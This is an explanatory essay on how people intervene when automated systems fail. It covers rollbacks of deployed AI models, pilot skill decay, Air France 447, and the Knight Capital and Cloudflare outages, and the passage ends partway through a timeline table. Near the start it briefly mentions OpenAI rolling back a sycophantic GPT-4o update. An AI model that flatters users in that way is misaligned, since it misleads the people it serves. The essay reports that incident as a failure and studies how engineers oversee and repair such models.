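# Human intervention in failures, rollbacks and repairs of deployed AI systems

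## What people must do when an AI system fails, and why automation leaves them unready

People must intervene when an AI system in public use, such as ChatGPT or Claude, misbehaves and its automatic safeguards don't stop it. Most of this work falls to engineers at the company that runs the system. They rarely have to do it, because companies test changes before release and use software to catch many of the faults that get past the tests. Aviation, chemical plants and power stations came to rely on automation in the same way decades earlier, which raised the worry that people who rarely step in will not be ready when they must. The standard account of this worry is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person who takes over when it fails.

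She called that person the operator, a word that fits a pilot, a control-room worker or an on-call engineer (the engineer whose turn it is to respond when a service fails). The operator has to notice the fault, find its cause, choose a mitigation, carry it out and check that it worked. A mitigation is any action that stops the harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause yet, so the order can change. Engineers who still have a working earlier version often restore it first and investigate later. Checking can be difficult, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows (a postmortem is a written account of what happened in an incident and why). The company, which makes Claude, withdrew a suspect piece of software from one of its models although its engineers had never reproduced the fault in that model, so they could hardly test whether the withdrawal had fixed it.

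### What engineers can change, and change back

People use "the model" to mean a trained network together with the text, settings and software a company uses to serve it. The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Serving software sends each request to a suitable machine and turns the network's probabilities into words. A change to any of these is an update, and a rollback restores the previous version.

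Fine-tuning produces new weights by training an existing model further to change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on good answers written by people or other models. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Teams often test many small adjustments separately and merge them into one updated model before launch, so engineers who restore the previous weights presumably lose the good adjustments along with the bad. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o to an earlier version in April 2025 took about 24 hours, which the company attributed to keeping the service stable. Engineers can instead fine-tune the current model to remove the fault. This may keep the improvements, but they have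 to train and test again.

Engineers can edit a system prompt without retraining the model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm and began the full rollback on Monday. But these edits can also do unforeseen damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes part of a drop in the coding tool's quality to an instruction about keeping answers short. Engineers removed the instruction four days after its release.

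Settings are about as easy to restore, at least technically. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in the same tool because some users had found it so slow that the screen seemed frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April. The change itself must have taken little of those five weeks, which the company spent hearing complaints and trying redesigns that made the setting easier to find.

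Repairing serving software can take longer. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip and offers it through its own platform and two cloud companies, so it may have to deploy a fix in many places. On 4 September 2025, its engineers began deploying a fix for misdirected requests, but the fix did not reach the last of those platforms until 18 September.

### The checks that make intervention rare

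An update goes through several checks before it reaches the public. Engineers use evaluations, which are sets of test tasks, to judge a model before or after release. In 2025, OpenAI evaluated each candidate model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran a separate group of safety evaluations, some of which could block a launch. Its staff also talked to each new model to see whether anything felt wrong, a check that the company acknowledged rests on judgement and taste.

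An A/B test gives the old version to one group of users and the new version to another, and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. An A/B test is good at finding out what users like, but it can miss a fault that users like.

A canary release checks only whether the new version breaks anything. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. A small share of traffic goes to the new version while software compares measurements such as error rates with those of the old one. Depending on the result, the release system continues the rollout, restores the old version or alerts a person. *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes keeping the old version running until the engineers trust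 its replacement, so that a rollback only means sending users back to it. According to *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017), Google's reliability engineers assumed that every new release might contain a bug, since some bugs appear only in live use.

These checks change the kind of fault that people have to deal with. An engineer will probably never have to diagnose an error that crashes the service or doubles its response time, because the canary comparison will catch it. The faults that engineers do have to diagnose have passed all the existing tests. One of the bugs that Anthropic described in 2026 got through several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automatic testing and the company's own daily use of the product. Anthropic's engineers then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

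### How operators lose the readiness they need

Bainbridge, writing about process plants, argued that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. But designers also make errors, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have planned any support for them. Broadly, the operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

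Taking over requires manual skill, which fades with disuse (researchers have measured this effect in airline pilots). An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do the job may control the process like a novice. An operator whose skills have faded also cannot tell whether a bad reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy last adjustment. These problems arise when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

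Barry Strauch matched these predictions to accidents in a 2017 paper that reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*. On one cruise ship, the automatic navigation system began to make wide turns, so the second mate switched it off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do. He did not know that the captain and staff captain, who had just left the bridge, had entered the wrong sea conditions and raised the limit on how far the ship could turn. His steering made the swings grow until the ship leaned 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were hurt. Bainbridge described such growing swings, but it is less clear that lost skill caused them here, since Strauch gives no evidence that the mate's steering skills had declined.

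Operators also lose knowledge when automation gives them little reason to use it. People recall well only what they use often, and Bainbridge compared the rest to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Operators develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using it and getting feedback, so a classroom course without practice has little lasting effect. Bainbridge also reported a concern at the time that the first automated plants relied on the skills of workers who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge is no better able to solve a problem than the operator who calls for help.

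An oil pipeline that burst in Michigan in 2010 supports her point about supervisors. Alarms went off almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, hundreds of miles away. For more than 17 hours, the controllers mistook them for signs of a column separation, a break in the flow caused by changes in elevation. Controllers fix a column separation by raising the pressure, so they twice ran the pumps, which pushed more oil out through the hole. They called their supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. The controllers had practised on simulators, but Strauch reports that the exercises had become routine and had not prepared them for this.

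Even an operator with well-practiced skills needs to know what the system is doing when it fails. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage". It consists more of predictions and partly made decisions about the process than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Workers who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and has to act on the little information in view.

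Even a highly motivated operator cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Lisanne Bainbridge drew this point from experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1950. The system therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also opposed artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

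Monitoring an automatic controller would be difficult even for a person who never tired. A company installs the controller because it decides faster than people do, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to run the process, it is hard to see why it should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She thought that where a person must check the details, the computer should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

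Automation can also hide a fault. A controller that corrects for a slow drift holds the readings steady until it can correct no further, and by then the drift may be too large to control. Strauch's example is a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines on the way to San Francisco. The autopilot steered harder and harder against the uneven thrust, reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the crew recovered only just in time. Because automation can hide faults in this way, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to raise an alarm at unusual corrections as well as unusual readings.

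Operators therefore need practice that their normal work doesn't provide. Those at a plant that hardly ever fails get no experience of handling failures, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, a simulator. She acknowledged that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and concluded that training should teach general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures can't cover such faults either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Operators at one plant she knew of seem to have felt the lack of practice themselves, since they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was there.

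The evidence shows that failures of this kind happen, but not how often. Strauch chose his accidents to illustrate Bainbridge's points, and he had helped investigate all three of those described above. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The Ironies of Automation*, found the same ironies persisting in case studies from three fields, but acknowledged that published cases cannot show how widespread the problem is. Strauch also reports that air transport in the United States has become safer. Two or three major accidents a year were not unusual in 1983, whereas in 2017 the country's most recent fatal airline jet accident had happened four years earlier. He attributes the improvement partly to more reliable hardware and software, along with better procedures, oversight and training. The argument therefore concerns the failures that remain after automation, and is no reason to think that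 people were safer without it.

### When to shut down instead of taking over

If operators are this poorly prepared to take over, a designer might prefer a system that doesn't require them to. For Bainbridge, the choice depends on how costly the process is to stop and how quickly it fails.

| Situation | What she recommended |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| Stopping is complex or costly, but the process can wait several minutes | A person can shut it down after working out what is happening |
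| The failure leaves less time than that | Operators buy time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator; if there are too many actions for the time, machines take some of them |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | Reliable automatic response, whatever it costs; if that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, do not build the process |

She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of something that operators cannot simply stop and have to stabilise, and a pressurised-water nuclear reactor as an example of a process that can fail within seconds.

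### What carries over to AI services

Most AI services belong near the top of that table, and this is the biggest difference between them and her plants. Engineers can often restore software to its earlier state before they understand what went wrong, whereas an aircraft with a dead engine cannot return to its state a minute earlier. A canary release that automatically restores the old version is very close to the cheap automatic shutdown she favoured, and it also keeps the service running.

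A rollback only works if the machine is healthy enough to accept the old version. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and an article from the computing association USENIX (2024) compared it to an outage at the monitoring company Datadog the year before. Both updates went out globally within a short time, and the affected services could not recover without much work by operators. A rollback also doesn't undo what users did with the bad answers they had already received, and it doesn't help with a fault that nobody has noticed.

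Bainbridge's point about operators losing manual skills applies poorly to language models. Engineers do not steer a model the way a pilot flies an aircraft, and staff have no manual mode in which they could answer the public's questions themselves. But engineers can lose the knowledge they need to diagnose failures and their familiarity with rollback tools, which may go unused for months. They may also face less time pressure than operators of other automated systems. Bainbridge conceded that people who are not rushed can be impressive problem solvers, and the quality of a model's answers can decline for weeks without causing an emergency. In such cases, an unprepared engineer is more likely to prolong the harm than to cause a crash.

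The half-hour limit on attention matters less for on-call engineers than it did in a control room, because they wait for an alert instead of watching a dial. The difficulty is now in choosing what the alerts should measure. If no measurement covers a fault, engineers depend on users to report it, and user complaints are a poor signal. Anthropic found the first reports in August 2025 hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback.

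Checking an AI system's answers in real time is at least as hopeless as Bainbridge said, though for a somewhat different reason. Anyone can recognize an error like a stray Thai word in an English answer, but nobody can read all the answers that go out to millions of users, and Anthropic's privacy rules restrict which conversations its engineers may open. The engineers judge the system by samples and averages instead, which is roughly the distant supervision that Bainbridge thought was the most one could expect.

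Of the problems seen in older automation, hidden faults apply most closely to AI systems. Anthropic said its evaluations missed the trouble partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, much as an autopilot can hide a failing engine by holding the plane on course. A patch can also hide a fault. In December 2024 the company's engineers worked around a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. They removed the patch in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that the patch had been hiding.

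People still have to intervene in some software incidents that involve automation. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, reviewed 189 reports of such incidents and found that people had to intervene in 75 per cent of them. The true share may well be lower, because people probably seldom write reports on incidents that software resolves by itself.

It is less certain that these interventions are rare enough for skills to fade. A large internet company may undo ordinary software changes often, which would give its engineers regular practice, as alarms do for the operators of Bainbridge's noisy plant. But OpenAI's staff would have had few chances to practise rolling back a model because of its behaviour, since the company counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Engineers may also retain their knowledge by writing the software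 they later have to repair. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, the software practitioner Uwe Friedrichsen expects people who hand such work to AI agents and only supervise to lose that advantage in time. He argues this from Bainbridge's paper, without measurements, and concedes that the loss is not yet visible.

Her argument is therefore a set of predictions that any particular failure may or may not bear out. Testing them takes answers to five questions:

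1. Who noticed the fault: a person inside the company, an automatic check or a user?
2. What did the responders know when they began, about the system in general and about its state at that moment?
3. What did they do?
4. Had they done it before, in earnest or in rehearsal?
5. How long did it take, from the update to the first sign of trouble and from there to the remedy?

Companies usually publish dates and actions, so the third and fifth questions are the easiest to answer. The question about practice is the hardest, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in the accounts above whether the people who carried out the rollbacks had ever rehearsed one. Bainbridge gives grounds only for suspecting that they had not.

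## Airline pilots who must suddenly fly without automation

Researchers have tested Bainbridge's predictions more thoroughly on airline pilots than on AI engineers. An autopilot flies most of a modern airline flight, so pilots get little practice flying by hand, but they have to take over at once if it disconnects. Experimenters can reproduce that moment by putting working pilots in a simulator and switching off the automation. The results mostly support Bainbridge, but they suggest she may have worried too much about pilots' manual flying skills and not enough about their ability to work out what is happening.

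### How precisely pilots fly by hand

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann compared randomly selected pilots from a European airline, 69 of whom flew short routes in the Airbus A320 and 57 of whom flew long routes in the much heavier A340. In the previous 30 days, the short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings at the controls, while the long-haul pilots had made about three.

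Experimenters disabled the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make, eight minutes before touchdown at a simulated Munich airport. The pilots then had to follow the radio beams that mark the path to the runway, in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The long-haul captains averaged almost 15,000 flying hours, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers, but this did not make up for their lack of landing practice.

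The two groups also flew different aircraft, which weakens the comparison. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, argued that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike and that pilots can probably control both with similar precision. But they acknowledged that the aircraft may account for some of the difference.

Their closer analysis of the same flights complicates Bainbridge's account of the unpractised operator who overshoots and corrects. On the vertical path, 78 per cent of short-haul pilots made frequent corrections, compared with 57 per cent of long-haul pilots, who more often stayed slightly off the path. The long-haul pilots may have tolerated small errors to save effort, or their heavier aircraft may have drifted more slowly.

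Most of the less practised pilots still flew acceptably. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. These pilots may well be among the same 126. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits allowed in a licence test. A failure rate of a quarter among the captains is worrying, but the rest would have passed on this measure with only three or four landings a month.

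### How well pilots keep track and diagnose

A pilot flying without automation also has to know where the aircraft is, remember what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested these mental skills separately from hand skills. There was reason to expect a difference, because in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and found that their hand skills lasted much better than their mental skills.

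Casner and his team recruited 16 volunteer pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew for about five hours in a simulator at NASA. A second pilot, working for the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots flew reasonably well by hand, though the researchers called them rusty. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, they strayed more than ten knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble in the busy moments when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flying conditions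 and 2 of 32 in the other.

Navigation went much worse. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it along the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misplaced the point at which they should give up the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot made no error of this kind. The rest had failed at some point to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

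The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally report them.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| The heading indicator was skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
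| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close enough to a stall to set off the warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument even though a working one was in view. The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument showed the right speed. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at most twice before resolving the problem, while the other half did so between 4 and 13 times.

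Pilots who keep following what the automation does may retain their mental skills better. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight and so lost the skill. That is plausible, but there were only 16 pilots, and the correlations could also arise if some had always been less attentive.

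The study also lacks an earlier test of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. The pilots volunteered, so they may have been better than average. Haslbeck's group chose most of its pilots at random for this reason.

The two groups' findings on hand flying seem to conflict because they measured it differently. Haslbeck's group measured small departures from the ideal path, while Casner's counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. A long-haul pilot can become less precise by the first measure and still do well by the second.

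### How fast skills fade

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can show whether this pattern holds outside aviation. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results on people who learned a skill, stopped using it and took a test later. Each result is the average score after the gap minus the average score just after training, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A result of −1 means that the average score fell by one standard deviation, which puts it below roughly 84 per cent of the original scores if these follow a bell curve.

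Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on mental tasks, which agrees with the cockpit studies. People can rehearse mental tasks in their heads, which should help them retain those skills better than physical ones. But Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed this way, so their figure describes people who did not.

In these results, longer gaps did not always mean greater skill loss. The average loss was about 1.0 after gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.4 after three to six months. After more than a year, it was 1.4 according to the abstract and about 1.3 according to the results section, but only three studies covered gaps that long. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and 88 per cent came from laboratories. The tasks also differed between gap lengths, which probably explains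 some of the unevenness.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on far more evidence about long gaps and covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without using the skill, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Arthur's team had also found that accuracy suffered more. Someone who returns to a task after half a year may therefore work at a convincing pace while making more mistakes.

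### Losing track of the situation

A person with all the necessary skill can still take over badly if they have not been following events. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it fits Bainbridge's view that an operator needs time to build up working storage. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the program failed, people who had a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide. The experimenters thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working things out to passively taking them in. People's understanding of the situation also depended on how much control they kept while working with the program.

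An operator who has lost a skill needs practice, perhaps over weeks, whereas one who has lost track of the situation needs information and some time to absorb it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) separates both problems from a third, in which a person has the skill and the information but defers to the machine. Many of the pilots who followed a faulty altimeter could have had any of these problems, and their mistakes alone do not show which.

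### Emergencies that pilots expect

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how well this practice prepares them. They gave 18 pilots three emergencies that airlines must include in regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure during take-off. Each pilot faced every emergency both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form, as it might occur on a real flight.

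The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the emergencies came in their familiar form. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly among pilots. The researchers concluded that pilots had plenty of practice at carrying out a response but little at recognising when they needed it. Pilots who know before a training session that an engine will fail don't have to diagnose the failure.

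The 2014 experiment also suggests this. Seven of its 16 pilots said that their airline's training at least sometimes included practice in dealing with puzzling instruments, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Their practice may have covered only a few familiar failures. The 1998 meta-analysis also hints at this. People lost 0.94 standard deviations when the later test resembled the original training and 2.07 when conditions differed, but only four results came from different conditions, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

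These results add to Bainbridge's doubts about simulators. Simulator training may not prepare people even for a familiar fault if they know during practice that it is coming. But pilots who practise with more varied and less predictable scenarios seem to cope better with unexpected situations later.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disconnected over the Atlantic. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, and all 228 people aboard died. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed those minutes from the flight recorders in its 2012 final report.

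The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 Greenwich time, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes and the computers no longer received consistent readings. The captain had left for his rest break about eight minutes earlier. One of the two remaining pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000, losing speed. The other pilot noticed the climb and the loss of speed readings, and told his colleague to go back down. The pilot at the controls lowered the nose a little, but not enough.

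At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and a pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot at the controls kept pulling it up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute.

The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings could become valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. At one point he thought they were flying much too fast. None of the three pilots ever said that the aircraft had stalled.

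The original fault, a disagreement between the speed readings, lasted less than a minute. There was a procedure for flying without reliable readings by setting a known nose angle and engine power. The crew never connected what they saw with that procedure. According to the BEA, the two pilots in the cockpit at the start had never trained at high altitude for unreliable airspeed or for flying by hand. Their training had also given them little exposure to stall warnings. The computers detected the disagreement, but the cockpit displays did not make it clear.

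The accident supports several of Bainbridge's warnings. The pilots had to take over without time to work out what was happening, and the automation did not fail in an obvious way. The accident is weaker evidence of skill decay, because the investigators pointed to training that the two pilots had never received. That lack of training is closer to her worry about later generations of operators.

The crew handled the plane poorly in the first few seconds, but they then had minutes to diagnose the problem, and the right diagnosis might have saved them if it had come early enough. The simulator pilots who later faced false airspeed readings did better in this respect. Fifteen of the 16 set off the stall warning, but 14 lowered the nose when they first felt it. However, they knew they were in an experiment, and they were in no danger.

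### Engineers with hours or days

On flight 447, the long stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. An engineer whose company has released a faulty model usually has far longer to respond, so some of the findings about pilots are less applicable. Precision at the controls hardly matters to someone who types commands and can read them before running them. A few extra seconds spent on a decision after automation fails also make little difference when the fault has already lasted a week.

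Engineers who don't understand a situation can also work it out more easily than pilots can, because they can read logs, compare the current version with the last one and ask the colleague who made the change. The initial shock should wear off too. All of this depends on records that show what happened, since an engineer without the relevant measurement is in much the same position as a pilot whose airspeed readings are all wrong.

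Extra time does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, though. The controllers of the Michigan pipeline had 17 hours and still got it wrong. Engineers can make the same mistake when a new fault resembles an old one, and they have not practised telling the two apart if their only drills involve faults they know are coming.

The evidence on forgetting applies less directly to engineers. The estimate that people lose half of their accuracy in six and a half months comes from skills that involve movement, so it can't be assumed to hold for rolling back a model. It is also uncertain whether engineers forget how to roll back a model sooner than how to diagnose a fault. Researchers had expected people to forget fixed sequences of steps, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, sooner than open-ended tasks such as problem solving. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, with losses of 0.71 standard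 deviations for fixed sequences and 1.04 for open-ended tasks. If this holds for engineers, they would remember how to restore an old version better than how to find out what was wrong with the new one. A rollback is also easier than a diagnosis to write down as a list of steps.

Gan and Gan apply the aviation research to people who check software with the help of an automated analysis service. They concede that the research shows pilots performing worse without automation but does not isolate the cause. They present a mathematical model in which an organisation decides how much practice to pay for. In one example, a better automatic checker leads the organisation to stop routine practice altogether. When the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent for staff at an organisation with a weaker checker who have kept practising.

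These are calculations from assumed values, and nobody has measured such a gap among engineers. In the example, the unpractised staff start retraining as soon as the checker fails, and within ten of the model's time periods they are only six percentage points behind. A team facing a fault that lasts several weeks may therefore be able to relearn part of the job during it, although its users have to put up with the errors in the meantime.

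## Knight Capital and Cloudflare, where engineers had to undo a change under pressure

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital made unintended trades for about 45 minutes while its technology staff searched for the cause, and lost more than $460 million. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, failed to deliver much of its traffic for about three hours. Both faults followed ordinary software changes, and both times engineers tried to restore an earlier state. Knight's rollback spread the fault to more machines, while Cloudflare's ended the outage after engineers had spent two hours finding out what to roll back.

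### How one of Knight's servers kept the old code

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated Knight. To settle, the firm accepted the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) without admitting or denying its findings. It also agreed to pay $12 million, the SEC (2013) announced.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For each customer's order, its order router, SMARS, sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part.

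The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code. Reusing the flag was harmless as long as the old code was gone from every server.

Power Peg had also become dangerous since Knight last used it. It originally used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the router's program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone switched it on after that, it would send orders to the market without stopping.

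Knight's technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing the code in stages could hardly have exposed the mistake, because the exchange's programme had not begun and presumably no order had yet carried the flag.

### What Knight's staff could see

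At about 8:01 a.m. New York time on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails to a group of Knight's staff that mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

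The SEC fairly called the e-mails a potential opportunity to fix the problem before trading began, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so some recipients may never have heard of it. Any who remembered it might have been reassured by the word "disabled".

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large volume of shares was building up in an account Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. But the account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

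Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits on each account, so a person had to know that this account had a limit of $2 million. When trading was heavy, the tool fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, which would have pointed to the source. Its limit on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these had.

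The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. It bought and sold more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than ten per cent.

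### A reasonable rollback that made things worse

While the router kept trading, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran Power Peg as well. The SEC does not say when the engineers did this, so how much of the loss came afterward is unknown.

The engineers sensibly suspected the new code. It had gone into use that morning, the trouble had started when the market opened, and the previous version of the router had handled orders for years. In most software incidents of this kind, removing the newest change does no harm, even if it didn't cause the problem.

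The previous week's software had been safe only because nobody sent it flagged orders. On 1 August, flagged orders kept arriving after the engineers restored it, and the flag made it run Power Peg.

The engineers might not have removed the new code if they had known that all the bad orders came from a single server, because they could have compared it with the other seven and found that it lacked that code. They might also have held back if they had known what the flag used to do, which would have shown them that the removal was dangerous. Someone at Knight had decided to reuse the flag and could perhaps have told them, but they would have needed to know which question to ask, and the firm's losses eventually came to about $10 million for each minute of trading.

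The engineers could also have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. Stopping it would have cost Knight some business but put nobody in physical danger, so it was the kind of process that Bainbridge thought should shut down automatically. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies in one of its groups, but not for the router. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

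This differs from skill decay, because there is no evidence that Knight's engineers once knew a better response and forgot it. The SEC did not report whether they had rehearsed. According to the SEC, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend in October 2011, and one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

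### How a database change broke Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can block requests with a bad score. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it uses to make this prediction. Software rebuilds the file every five minutes and copies it to every machine in the network, because bots change their tactics quickly. Each new copy is therefore an update to the settings of a deployed model.

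According to the postmortem that Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, engineers changed a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, which let users see the details of underlying tables that they could already use. The query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. It had always returned one set of columns, but after the change it also returned copies from the underlying tables, so features appeared in the file more than once.

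The software that read the file had room for 200 features, and the model used about 60. Cloudflare said the file had doubled, which would make only about 120, so either it already held more than 60 or it more than doubled. When the file exceeded 200 features, the software couldn't handle it and crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' websites saw error pages.

The software did not crash for customers still on an older version, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites set to block bots would therefore have turned away many real people.

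| Time (UTC) | What happened on 18 November |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects a problem, and staff begin investigating a minute later |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | Staff try to restore Workers KV, a storage service that looks like the source of the trouble |
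| 13:05 | Staff bypass the failing software for Workers KV and a login service, and errors fall |
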